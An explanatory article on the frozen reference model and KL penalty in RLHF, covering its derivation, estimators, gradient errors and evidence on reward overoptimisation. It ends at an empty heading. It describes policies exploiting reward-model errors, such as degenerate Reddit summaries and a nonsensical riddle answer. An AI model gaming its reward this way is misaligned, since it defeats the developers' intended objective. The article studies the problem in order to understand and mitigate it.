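# The supervised fine-tuned model as a fixed anchor in preference optimisation, and whether it limits reward hacking

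## What is the frozen reference model, and what was it meant to prevent?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it a wide command of language but does not make it good at answering requests, so developers train it further, partly on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Training on these judgements is called preference optimisation. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model receives a numerical reward for answers that people would probably prefer.

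During RLHF, developers have usually kept a copy of the starting model and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model in training drifts away from that copy. The copy is called the reference model, or anchor. It is frozen, meaning its parameters never change, and it only supplies probabilities for comparison.

### Three stages, followed through one summary

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a basic three-step pipeline: train a model that can follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. Lambert places today's RLHF within a longer sequence that also includes training on verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the reward model.

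*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early, well-documented example of how the steps fit together. It describes how models were trained at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one post, a nervous 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date, a cycle ride to the beach the next day.

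In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developers train the pretrained model to imitate summaries that the posters wrote. The result is the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. For the beach post, it produced a passable summary that mentioned the date and the beach but left out that this was the poster's first date and that he was nervous. One weakness of imitation, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, is that the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a poorly chosen synonym.

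From here on, the model is also called a policy. Given a post $x$, it assigns every possible summary $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is the product of the probabilities it gives each token of the summary in turn.

In the second stage, labellers read pairs of summaries of the same post and pick the better one. The developers then train a reward model on those choices. It starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links these numbers to choices:

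$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two summaries have equal scores, the reward model predicts that labellers will split evenly between them. If one scores 1 point higher, the model predicts that labellers will choose it 73% of the time, and a 3-point lead raises this to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

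The score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality that people want from a summary. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the reason for using a learned reward model as a substitute, which is that nobody can compute the true reward. The learned reward has faults. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model in the Reddit study scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

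The third stage is policy optimisation. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, and a second copy stays frozen as the reference. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training program subtracts the penalty for drift. The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then makes summaries with high net reward slightly more probable and those with low net reward slightly less probable. Stiennon and colleagues repeated this for a million summaries. The trained policy's summary of the beach post included both the first date and the nerves.

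### Measuring drift

The penalty is a coefficient, β, multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the policy to the reference:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. Suppose that only two summaries of the beach post were possible, A and B, and that the reference gave each a probability of 0.5. If training raises A to 0.9, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If the reference had instead given A a probability of 0.01, the divergence for the same final policy would be about 3.8 nats. Making a rare response common therefore produces a much larger divergence than favouring one that was already common.

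KL divergence is asymmetric, which is why Lambert calls the common phrase "KL distance" loose in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 lecture that accompanies the book. Swapping the two distributions in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. The formula weights each response by how often the policy produces it, so a response that the policy has stopped producing adds nothing to the sum. If the policy drops B altogether, when the reference gave it half the probability, the divergence is only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

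### Overfitting and overoptimisation

Overfitting, in the ordinary sense, happens when a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same kind. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports two cases from the development of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The SFT models began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, but the researchers trained them for sixteen passes because human ratings kept improving. The reward model overfitted within a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, because each response appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt together. Developers can detect this kind of overfitting by setting some examples aside and checking the model's accuracy on them.

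That check can miss overoptimisation. The held-out examples come from the same sources as the training comparisons, so a reward model can do well on them and still fail later, once the policy has changed. As training pushes the policy towards higher scores, it starts to produce summaries unlike any that labellers have compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. If it gives some odd style a high score, training makes that style common, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

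Stiennon and colleagues deliberately overoptimised a policy against an early reward model, moving it about 250 nats from the reference. One post they had it summarise is by a 28-year-old in San Jose who wants to learn gymnastics. The summary describes a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" the hobby, and ends with a misspelt, obscene plea for change. The summaries of posts about an unrepaired fridge and a lost job use nearly the same words. The researchers remark that the summaries keep the rough gist of each post, but no labeller would want them.

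Terminology varies in the literature. *RLCD* (2023), a paper on generating preference data with a language model, describes the KL term as mitigating "overfitting to the reward model", while *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey, uses "reward overoptimization" for a policy that exploits the reward model's imperfections. The second name is better because the reward model need not have overfitted anything.

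### From melodies to InstructGPT

The frozen reference model predates RLHF on language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs. Its tunes lacked direction, and 63% of its notes fell in passages of excessive repetition. The researchers then wrote rules of music theory into a reward and trained the network on it, penalising divergence from a frozen copy of the original network. They knew that their rules captured only part of what makes a good tune. They used the copy to preserve what the network had learned from real songs and to keep its output varied.

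A comparison run with the rules but no anchor showed the drift that the anchor was meant to prevent. It ended up choosing notes to which the original network gave an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random choice among the 38 available actions would give. The anchored versions all stayed closer to the songs, and repetition still fell to almost nothing.

Their second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, was less reassuring. The network could score well by repeatedly producing the one-letter molecule "N" or long chains of carbon, so the researchers added penalties to the reward itself. Even with these penalties and the anchor, the finished model tended to produce simple, carbon-heavy molecules, and its average score on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Jaques and colleagues explain that simple strings score well and that carbon was already likely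 under the original network. The anchor therefore did little to discourage these molecules.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the penalty to a large pretrained model, GPT-2, with a reward learned from human choices. For continuing passages of fiction, their reference was an SFT model trained on books, but their main summarisation runs used the pretrained model itself. They wanted the penalty to keep the text varied and coherent, and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. Labellers in the fiction tasks judged only whether a continuation was cheerful or vivid, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it sensible and on topic. They held the policy to a divergence of 6 or 10 nats by adjusting β during training.

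A year later, Stiennon and colleagues anchored their summariser to the SFT model, with β set to 0.05, to discourage collapse onto a single kind of output and to keep summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. They no longer gave coherence as a reason. Labellers were now comparing whole summaries, so an incoherent one would lose anyway.

By the time of InstructGPT, the penalty's stated purpose had narrowed again. Ouyang and colleagues applied it at every token, and the only reason they gave was to mitigate overoptimisation of the reward model. When performance dropped on some public benchmarks, they addressed this separately by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text.

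### Four jobs for one penalty

Across these works the same subtracted term acquired four jobs: keeping text fluent, keeping the policy where the reward model is accurate, preserving skills, and preserving variety. A little algebra shows why one term could seem to do so much. The divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = -H(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

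Here $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Subtracting the divergence therefore favours both higher entropy and responses that are likely under the reference.

Ziegler and colleagues tested the two parts of the penalty separately, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment, trained on product reviews, as the reward. With no penalty, the policy continued quite different passages of fiction with the same string, in which "These" and "easily" each appeared three times in a row. With a bonus for entropy alone, the gibberish became more varied. Both policies averaged a score equivalent to 99.97% positive. Since the entropy bonus did not make the text fluent, fluency depended on closeness to the reference.

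The anchor can keep text fluent even when the model is trained towards the wrong objective. The same team once introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, in a way that still kept the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, overnight training produced a model that wrote coherent, sexually explicit continuations of innocuous passages.

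Using the reference to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate also assumes that the reward model's errors grow with divergence from the reference. That relationship is loose at best. Labellers in the Reddit study compared summaries from the current policy, the original posters and several baselines as well as the SFT model, so the reward model's training data covered more than the reference's own output. Developers can also deal with the shift in the policy's output by collecting new comparisons on it and retraining the reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did, but an anchor is attractive partly because it needs no new labels.

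The penalty protects skills even less directly. Developers compute it on responses to the training prompts, which for InstructGPT were about 31,000 customer requests. It does not directly affect how the model responds to tasks unlike those prompts, so any protection there has to carry over from the training prompts.

As for variety, if reward is the only objective, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) credits the KL penalty with preventing this collapse. How strongly it does so depends on β. In the beach post example, if A and B are equally likely under the reference and β is 0.05, abandoning B adds a penalty of 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.035 units of reward, and raises the average reward by half the gap between the two scores. Abandoning B therefore becomes better than keeping the even split once A leads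 by about 0.07. At that lead, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that labellers would choose A only 52% of the time.

Whether the penalty does each of the four jobs therefore has to be tested for a given penalty strength and reward model. An experiment confirming that it does one of them does not show that it does the other three.

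## How is the penalty calculated, and what policy does it aim for?

Subtracting the penalty from the reward gives policy optimisation a single objective to maximise. For a given prompt $x$, it is the policy's average reward minus β times its divergence from the reference:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

For any fixed reference, reward and positive β, exactly one policy maximises $J$.

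### Deriving the optimum

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a compact derivation. The unknowns are the probabilities $\pi(y)$, one for each possible response, and they must add up to 1. Writing the averages as sums, and adding a Lagrange multiplier λ to enforce that condition, gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \lambda\Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big)$$

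At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each probability is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\Big(\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\Big) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta + c$, where $c$ is the same for every response. Taking exponentials, and choosing $c$ so that the probabilities total 1, gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

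Multiplying each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives the best policy. Adding a constant to every reward does not change this policy, so the reward model's arbitrary zero point does not matter. The scale of the rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how widely the rewards vary.

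Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that no other policy does as well. The objective can be rewritten as

$$J(\pi) = \beta\big[\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)\big]$$

$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising $J$ means minimising the divergence from the policy to $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero only when the two are identical. Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the "reward-tilted reference".

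### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. The reference model produces A 90% of the time, B 9.9% of the time and C 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores them 1, 2 and 5. The scores for A and B are correct, but C exploits an error in the reward model, and its true reward is −3.

With β at 1, the multipliers are $e^1$, $e^2$ and $e^5$, or about 2.7, 7.4 and 148. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 2.446, 0.732 and 0.148, which add up to 3.326. Dividing each by that total gives the optimal policy: 73.5% A, 22.0% B and 4.5% C. The same calculation for other values of β gives the following results.

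| Policy | A | B | C | KL from reference (nats) | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Optimum at β = 2 | 84.1% | 15.2% | 0.7% | 0.02 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 73.5% | 22.0% | 4.5% | 0.20 | 1.40 | 1.04 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 19.5% | 15.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 | 3.74 | −1.43 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward improves slightly and then collapses. This overoptimisation is not a training failure, since every row is the exact optimum of its objective. The anchor keeps C rare only while β is large enough. The reference model makes A 900 times as likely as C, and the natural logarithm of 900 is 6.8, so C becomes more likely than A once its four-point lead in proxy reward exceeds 6.8β, which happens when β drops below about 0.59. With β at 0.05, the value in the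 Reddit summarisation study, a lead of only about 0.34 points would be enough.

In this example, the anchor also limits the true reward the policy can reach. The highest true reward at any β is about 1.125, near β = 1.8, whereas a policy that always produced B would get 2. The penalty depends on how far a response's probability has moved, regardless of whether the response is good. Always producing B gives a divergence of 2.31 nats, so at β = 1 that policy has a net score of −0.31, well below the reference's 1.10.

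If the reference assigns a response zero probability, the target policy does too, however high the reward, because zero times any finite multiplier is zero. Giving the response any probability would make the divergence infinite. This guarantee rarely applies, because standard models that generate text token by token assign every sequence some positive probability, as Dymetman notes. Developers therefore have to rely on the reference assigning small probabilities to unwanted responses, and the multiplier $\exp(r/\beta)$ can offset even a very small one.

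### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The reference is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the evidence from the reward, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. A smaller β makes the same reward count as stronger evidence. In the worked example, the prior odds of C against A are 1 to 900. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies those odds by $e^4$, or about 55, to give roughly 1 to 16. At β = 0.5, it multiplies them by $e^8$, or about 2,981, to give 3.3 to 1 in favour of C.

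On this view, policy optimisation is a form of variational inference, which approximates a hard-to-compute posterior with the nearest distribution from a more manageable family. Korbak and colleagues argue that this describes RLHF better than reward maximisation does. They note that without the penalty, the policy would collapse onto one response even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also cite generative distributional control, which trains a model towards a target distribution and gets comparable results, though it isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning. From this they conclude that RLHF works because it matches a target distribution.

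Korbak and colleagues' account distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach the right one. In the worked example at β = 0.5, the target itself is wrong, so better training would not help. The Bayesian reading explains the form of the penalty, but it does not guarantee that the posterior is a good policy. Bayes' rule leads to sound conclusions only if the evidence is sound, and the formula gives the reward model's score for C full weight even if C is very unlike the reward model's training data. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models have exploitable errors and that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also say it does not yet explain why average reward in RLHF grows roughly in line with the square root of the divergence.

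The second kind of failure arises because a neural network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly. The best policy it can represent is then the one with the smallest divergence to $\pi^*$, and that policy may look quite different from $\pi^*$. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs and a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. The reference model gives the three correct outputs probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%. As β approaches zero, the exact optimum drops the wrong outputs and keeps the correct ones in the same proportions, giving 20%, 44% and 36%.

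Suppose, however, that the network is limited to two other policies. The first keeps those proportions but is wrong 7% of the time. The second is wrong 2% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. When β is below about 0.064, the second has the higher value of $J$. A low β can therefore reduce variety even when the exact optimum would preserve it.

### Estimating the divergence from samples

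The divergence is an average over every possible response, and there are too many to list. In Ziegler and colleagues' fiction experiments, each continuation had 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than $10^{112}$ continuations. So developers estimate the divergence from responses that the policy has just generated.

In Lambert's code, the policy generates a response, and the program then runs that response through both the policy and the frozen reference to get the log-probability each assigns to every token. If the policy assigns a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference assigns it 0.1, the difference in log-probability is ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. Adding up the differences over all the tokens gives an estimate of the divergence between the two models, based on that one response.

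This procedure only measures drift. The program also has to use the estimate in the update to penalise it. Lambert shows a training run of OLMo-2-7B in which the program logged the divergence throughout but β was zero, so the reference had no effect on training.

Single samples give a noisy estimate, and developers use three formulas for it. Write δ for $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$, the reference's probability for the sampled token or response divided by the policy's. The estimators are then

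$$k_1 = -\log \delta, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \delta)^2, \qquad k_3 = \delta - 1 - \log \delta$$

For the policy that is optimal at β = 1 in the worked example, they take these values:

| Sampled response | Policy's probability | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.5% | −0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 22.0% | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| C | 4.5% | 3.80 | 7.21 | 2.82 |
| Average | | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

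The true divergence is 0.20. The k1 estimator has the right average, but its value for A is negative, which a divergence can never be. The k2 estimator is never negative, but its average here is twice the true divergence. The third estimator, k3, adds $\delta - 1$ to k1. This term averages zero over the policy's samples, so k3 also has the right average, and it is never negative.

*Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020) compared the three estimators on pairs of bell curves. When the curves were very close together, with a true divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When they were further apart, with a divergence of 0.5, k2 was 25% too high on average. The standard deviation was then 2 times the true value for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, a smaller advantage for k3. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better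 than k2. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rejects this as a general rule, because k3 can have infinite variance when the tails of the two distributions differ greatly.

### From an estimate to an update

Training changes the policy's parameters along the gradient of the objective, the direction in which a small change improves the objective most. The gradient of the divergence has two parts because changing the parameters alters both each response's log-ratio and how often the policy produces that response.

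PPO implementations traditionally put the penalty in the reward. They subtract β times k1 from the reward model's score and treat the result as a fixed number, which gives the correct gradient on average. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer algorithm, samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Lambert notes that standard GRPO instead puts the penalty in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Training then differentiates the estimate directly.

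This second method usually gives the wrong gradient, as Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show. Differentiating the estimate for each sampled response accounts for the change in its log-ratio but leaves out the change in how often the policy produces it. The consequences differ between the three estimators:

- With k1 in the loss, the reference has no effect at all. Its log-probability does not depend on the policy's parameters, so it vanishes on differentiation, and what remains averages zero. The term only adds noise.
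- With k2 in the loss, the gradient is correct on average as long as the responses come from the current policy, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence itself.
- With k3 in the loss, the gradient is that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the divergence with the two distributions swapped.

The error with k3 grows as the policy moves away from the reference. For each sampled response, the correct gradient pulls the probability back with a strength of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, whereas k3 uses $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. When C has risen from 0.1% to 65%, the correct strength is about 6.5, but the k3 strength can never exceed 1. When a response is a hundred times rarer than under the reference, the correct strength is −4.6 and the k3 strength is −99. Liu and colleagues warn that k3 therefore restrains common responses too weakly and can cause explosive updates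 for rare ones.

Training with k3 in the loss also aims for a different policy. Tang and Munos give its optimum as

$$\pi^*_{\text{swapped}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where the constant λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities total 1. In the worked example at β = 1, λ is only just above 5, so the denominator for C is close to zero. C takes about 74% of the probability, where the intended penalty would allow 4.5%, and the expected true reward is −1.94. To hold C to 4.5%, developers would have to raise β to about 3.8. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) likewise finds the swapped divergence vulnerable to excessive rewards.

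Another error arises because responses consist of many tokens. An early token influences which tokens follow, and so how far the rest of the response drifts. A loss that treats each token's divergence separately ignores this influence, and Tang and Munos show that it gives at best part of the gradient for the whole response. Their correction weights each token's update by the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response.

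The published GRPO method puts k3 in the loss, and Tang and Munos list the widely used open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct among the projects that these errors may affect.

### What the errors do in training

Liu and colleagues trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 7,300 problems, with β at 0.5. Using k1 in the loss gave training curves almost identical to those with no penalty, as expected from the algebra. Using k2 or k3 in the loss restrained the policy and lowered its reward compared with no penalty. The policy trained with k2 stayed closer to the reference and varied less than the one trained with k3.

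In the larger study, *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, with β between 0.05 and 1. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at several settings, which suggests that the added noise is not always as harmless as it was in the smaller experiment. With k3 in the reward, training partly or completely collapsed at every setting. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, but k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage over k3 in the loss for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on university-level science questions, which were outside the model's training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantage was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science.

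These results are good evidence that the implementation matters, but they do not show that the penalty itself helped. Raising β made the models worse, and in a further experiment on code reasoning, training with no penalty worked best. Shah and colleagues also could not fully explain why one stable version did better than the other. The penalty had a clearer benefit in asynchronous training, where responses come from a copy of the policy that is several updates old. There, both k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

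Comparisons of training with and without an anchor are therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows how the penalty was implemented. A run with k1 in the loss effectively has no anchor, and a run with k3 in the loss has a different anchor from the one in the usual formula.

Several developers have since changed their code. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from DeepSeek, describes multiplying k3 by the ratio of each token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the older policy that generated it. This ratio corrects for slightly outdated samples. Because the ratio also depends on the current parameters, differentiating the product recovers the part of each token's gradient that plain k3 leaves out. DeepSeek's researchers say the original version gave unbounded weight to tokens that had become much less likely under the current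 policy than under the reference, which made the updates noisy and training unstable.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) instead reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses k2 for models that do not generate text strictly from left to right. When the researchers applied k3 to whole responses, its exponential term made it unstable.

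### Choosing β, or choosing a distance

With a fixed β, developers set the price of drift and find out afterwards how far the policy has moved. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence, $D^*$, and used a controller that adjusts β during training to reach it. If the current divergence from the reference is $D$, the relative error is

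$$e = \frac{D - D^*}{D^*}$$

The controller limits $e$ to between −0.2 and 0.2, then multiplies β by $1 + 0.1e$. If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the relative error $e$ is 0.5, which is reduced to 0.2, so β rises by 2%. If the policy is at 5.7 nats, $e$ is −0.05 and β falls by 0.5%. Each adjustment is small, but a hundred successive increases of 2% would multiply β by about seven.

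The controller makes the result less sensitive to the scale of the rewards, because β adjusts if the rewards double. Developers still have to choose the target, and the right one depends on where the reward model's errors are. In the worked example, C is rare with a target of 0.02 nats, which corresponds to β = 2, but dominates with a target of 4 nats, which corresponds to a β of about 0.5. According to Lambert, developers later returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for training reasoning models dropped the penalty.

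When the reward is simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Dymetman proposes choosing the desired accuracy and working out β from it. If the reference is correct with probability $a$ and the target accuracy is $\mu$, the formula for the optimum gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}}$$

Raising accuracy from 50% to 95% requires a β of about 0.34, and reaching 99% requires about 0.22. The calculation applies to the exact optimum, which a real network may not reach.

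DeepSeek's researchers found that different domains benefited from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none could give better results in mathematics.

### The anchor and PPO's limit on each update

PPO also uses a separate limit, called a clip, that is easy to confuse with the anchor. To save time, PPO generates a large batch of responses and makes several updates from it. The clip compares the current policy with the "old" policy that generated the batch, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and limits how much the updates can gain from changing each token's probability. If a token belongs to a response that did better than expected, raising its probability beyond $1 + \varepsilon$ times the old value brings no further gain, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. GRPO uses the same clip. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes both the clip, measured from $\pi_{\text{old}}$,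 and the penalty, measured from the anchor, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

The difference matters because the old policy changes with every batch, so the clip limits only the speed of change, while the anchor discourages total drift. If C were a single token and its probability rose by 20% per batch, that probability would go from 0.1% to more than 65% in 36 batches without exceeding the clip. Its log-ratio to the frozen reference would climb from zero to about 6.5 nats, and the penalty would grow with it.

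The two restraints are also easy to confuse because their names are similar. The original PPO paper included a version with an adaptive KL penalty, which doubled or halved its coefficient to keep the divergence from the old policy near a target. The controller of Ziegler and colleagues measures divergence from the frozen reference instead. Developers can use one restraint without the other. For example, Lambert describes recipes from 2026 for tool-using models that limit drift from the policy that generated the responses but do not penalise drift from a reference.

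## Does the penalty stop a policy from exploiting reward-model errors?

A developer choosing β needs to know how far a policy can drift from the SFT model before higher reward-model scores stop indicating better answers. To test this, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying β so that the policies ended at different divergences from the SFT model. Human labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written.

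Under light optimisation, the summaries improved. Under heavier optimisation, labellers' preference for them fell further and further below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the predictions became anti-correlated with actual preference. The policy that wrote about the "dude" and his postponed hobby, 250 nats from the reference, was at the most heavily optimised end of this range.

The result shows that drift can do harm and that a large enough β would have kept the policy on the rising part of the curve. It does not show whether a penalty is a good way to keep the policy there, because every policy in the comparison had a penalty and there was no unpenalised policy at the same distance to compare them with.

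The same study measured how often the reward model and the SFT model's own log-probability agreed with labellers about which of two summaries was better. For pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model, the reward model of that size agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time. For pairs from the trained policy, agreement fell to 62.3%, probably in part because the comparisons were harder, as labellers also agreed less with one another. The log-probability's agreement with labellers fell from 54.3% to 47.3%, which is no better than chance. One of the KL penalty's two terms favours responses that are likely under the SFT model. Among the trained policy's summaries, that term did not favour the better ones, so the penalty could limit how far the policy moved from the SFT model but could not distinguish good changes from bad.

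### Measuring the rise and fall

Human comparisons are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and this "gold" reward model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 such comparisons. They then optimised the policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score, shifted so that the initial policy averaged zero.

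They used two methods of optimisation, PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling. Best-of-$n$ sampling does not train the policy further. The policy generates $n$ answers, and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The resulting divergence from the initial policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats when $n$ is 1,000.

One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates overoptimisation. A 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" best of 10 answers, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100 answers, it ranked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris best, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

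Results for single questions are erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores fitted these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying several. They chose the first using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it by extending the experiment to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

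In the second formula, the gold score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. It returns to its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times as large, where the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats and returns to its starting level at 148 nats.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Policy size mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. A safe distance therefore depends mainly on the reward model, and a developer who changes the reward model cannot assume that the old β is still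 suitable.

The effect of a given divergence, measured in nats, also depends on the method. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-$n$ both to reach a given gold score and to overoptimise. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that add divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter its behaviour.

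*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same rise and fall, averaged over three runs, with different models (a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model).

### Why the gold score falls

Ordinary noise in the reward model cannot explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy score equals the true reward plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of a high-scoring answer's lead then comes from real quality and half from error, so selecting for the proxy still raises the true reward, but by only half as much as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this result and infer that something else must cause the decline.

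Gao and colleagues' explanation is that the reward model's errors change as optimisation changes the policy. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the comparisons, and at some point the extra length no longer helps. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

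An anchor limits drift, so it could plausibly help with this second kind of error. It helps much less with ordinary noise, which also affects answers close to the reference.

### What the penalty changed in Gao and colleagues' experiment

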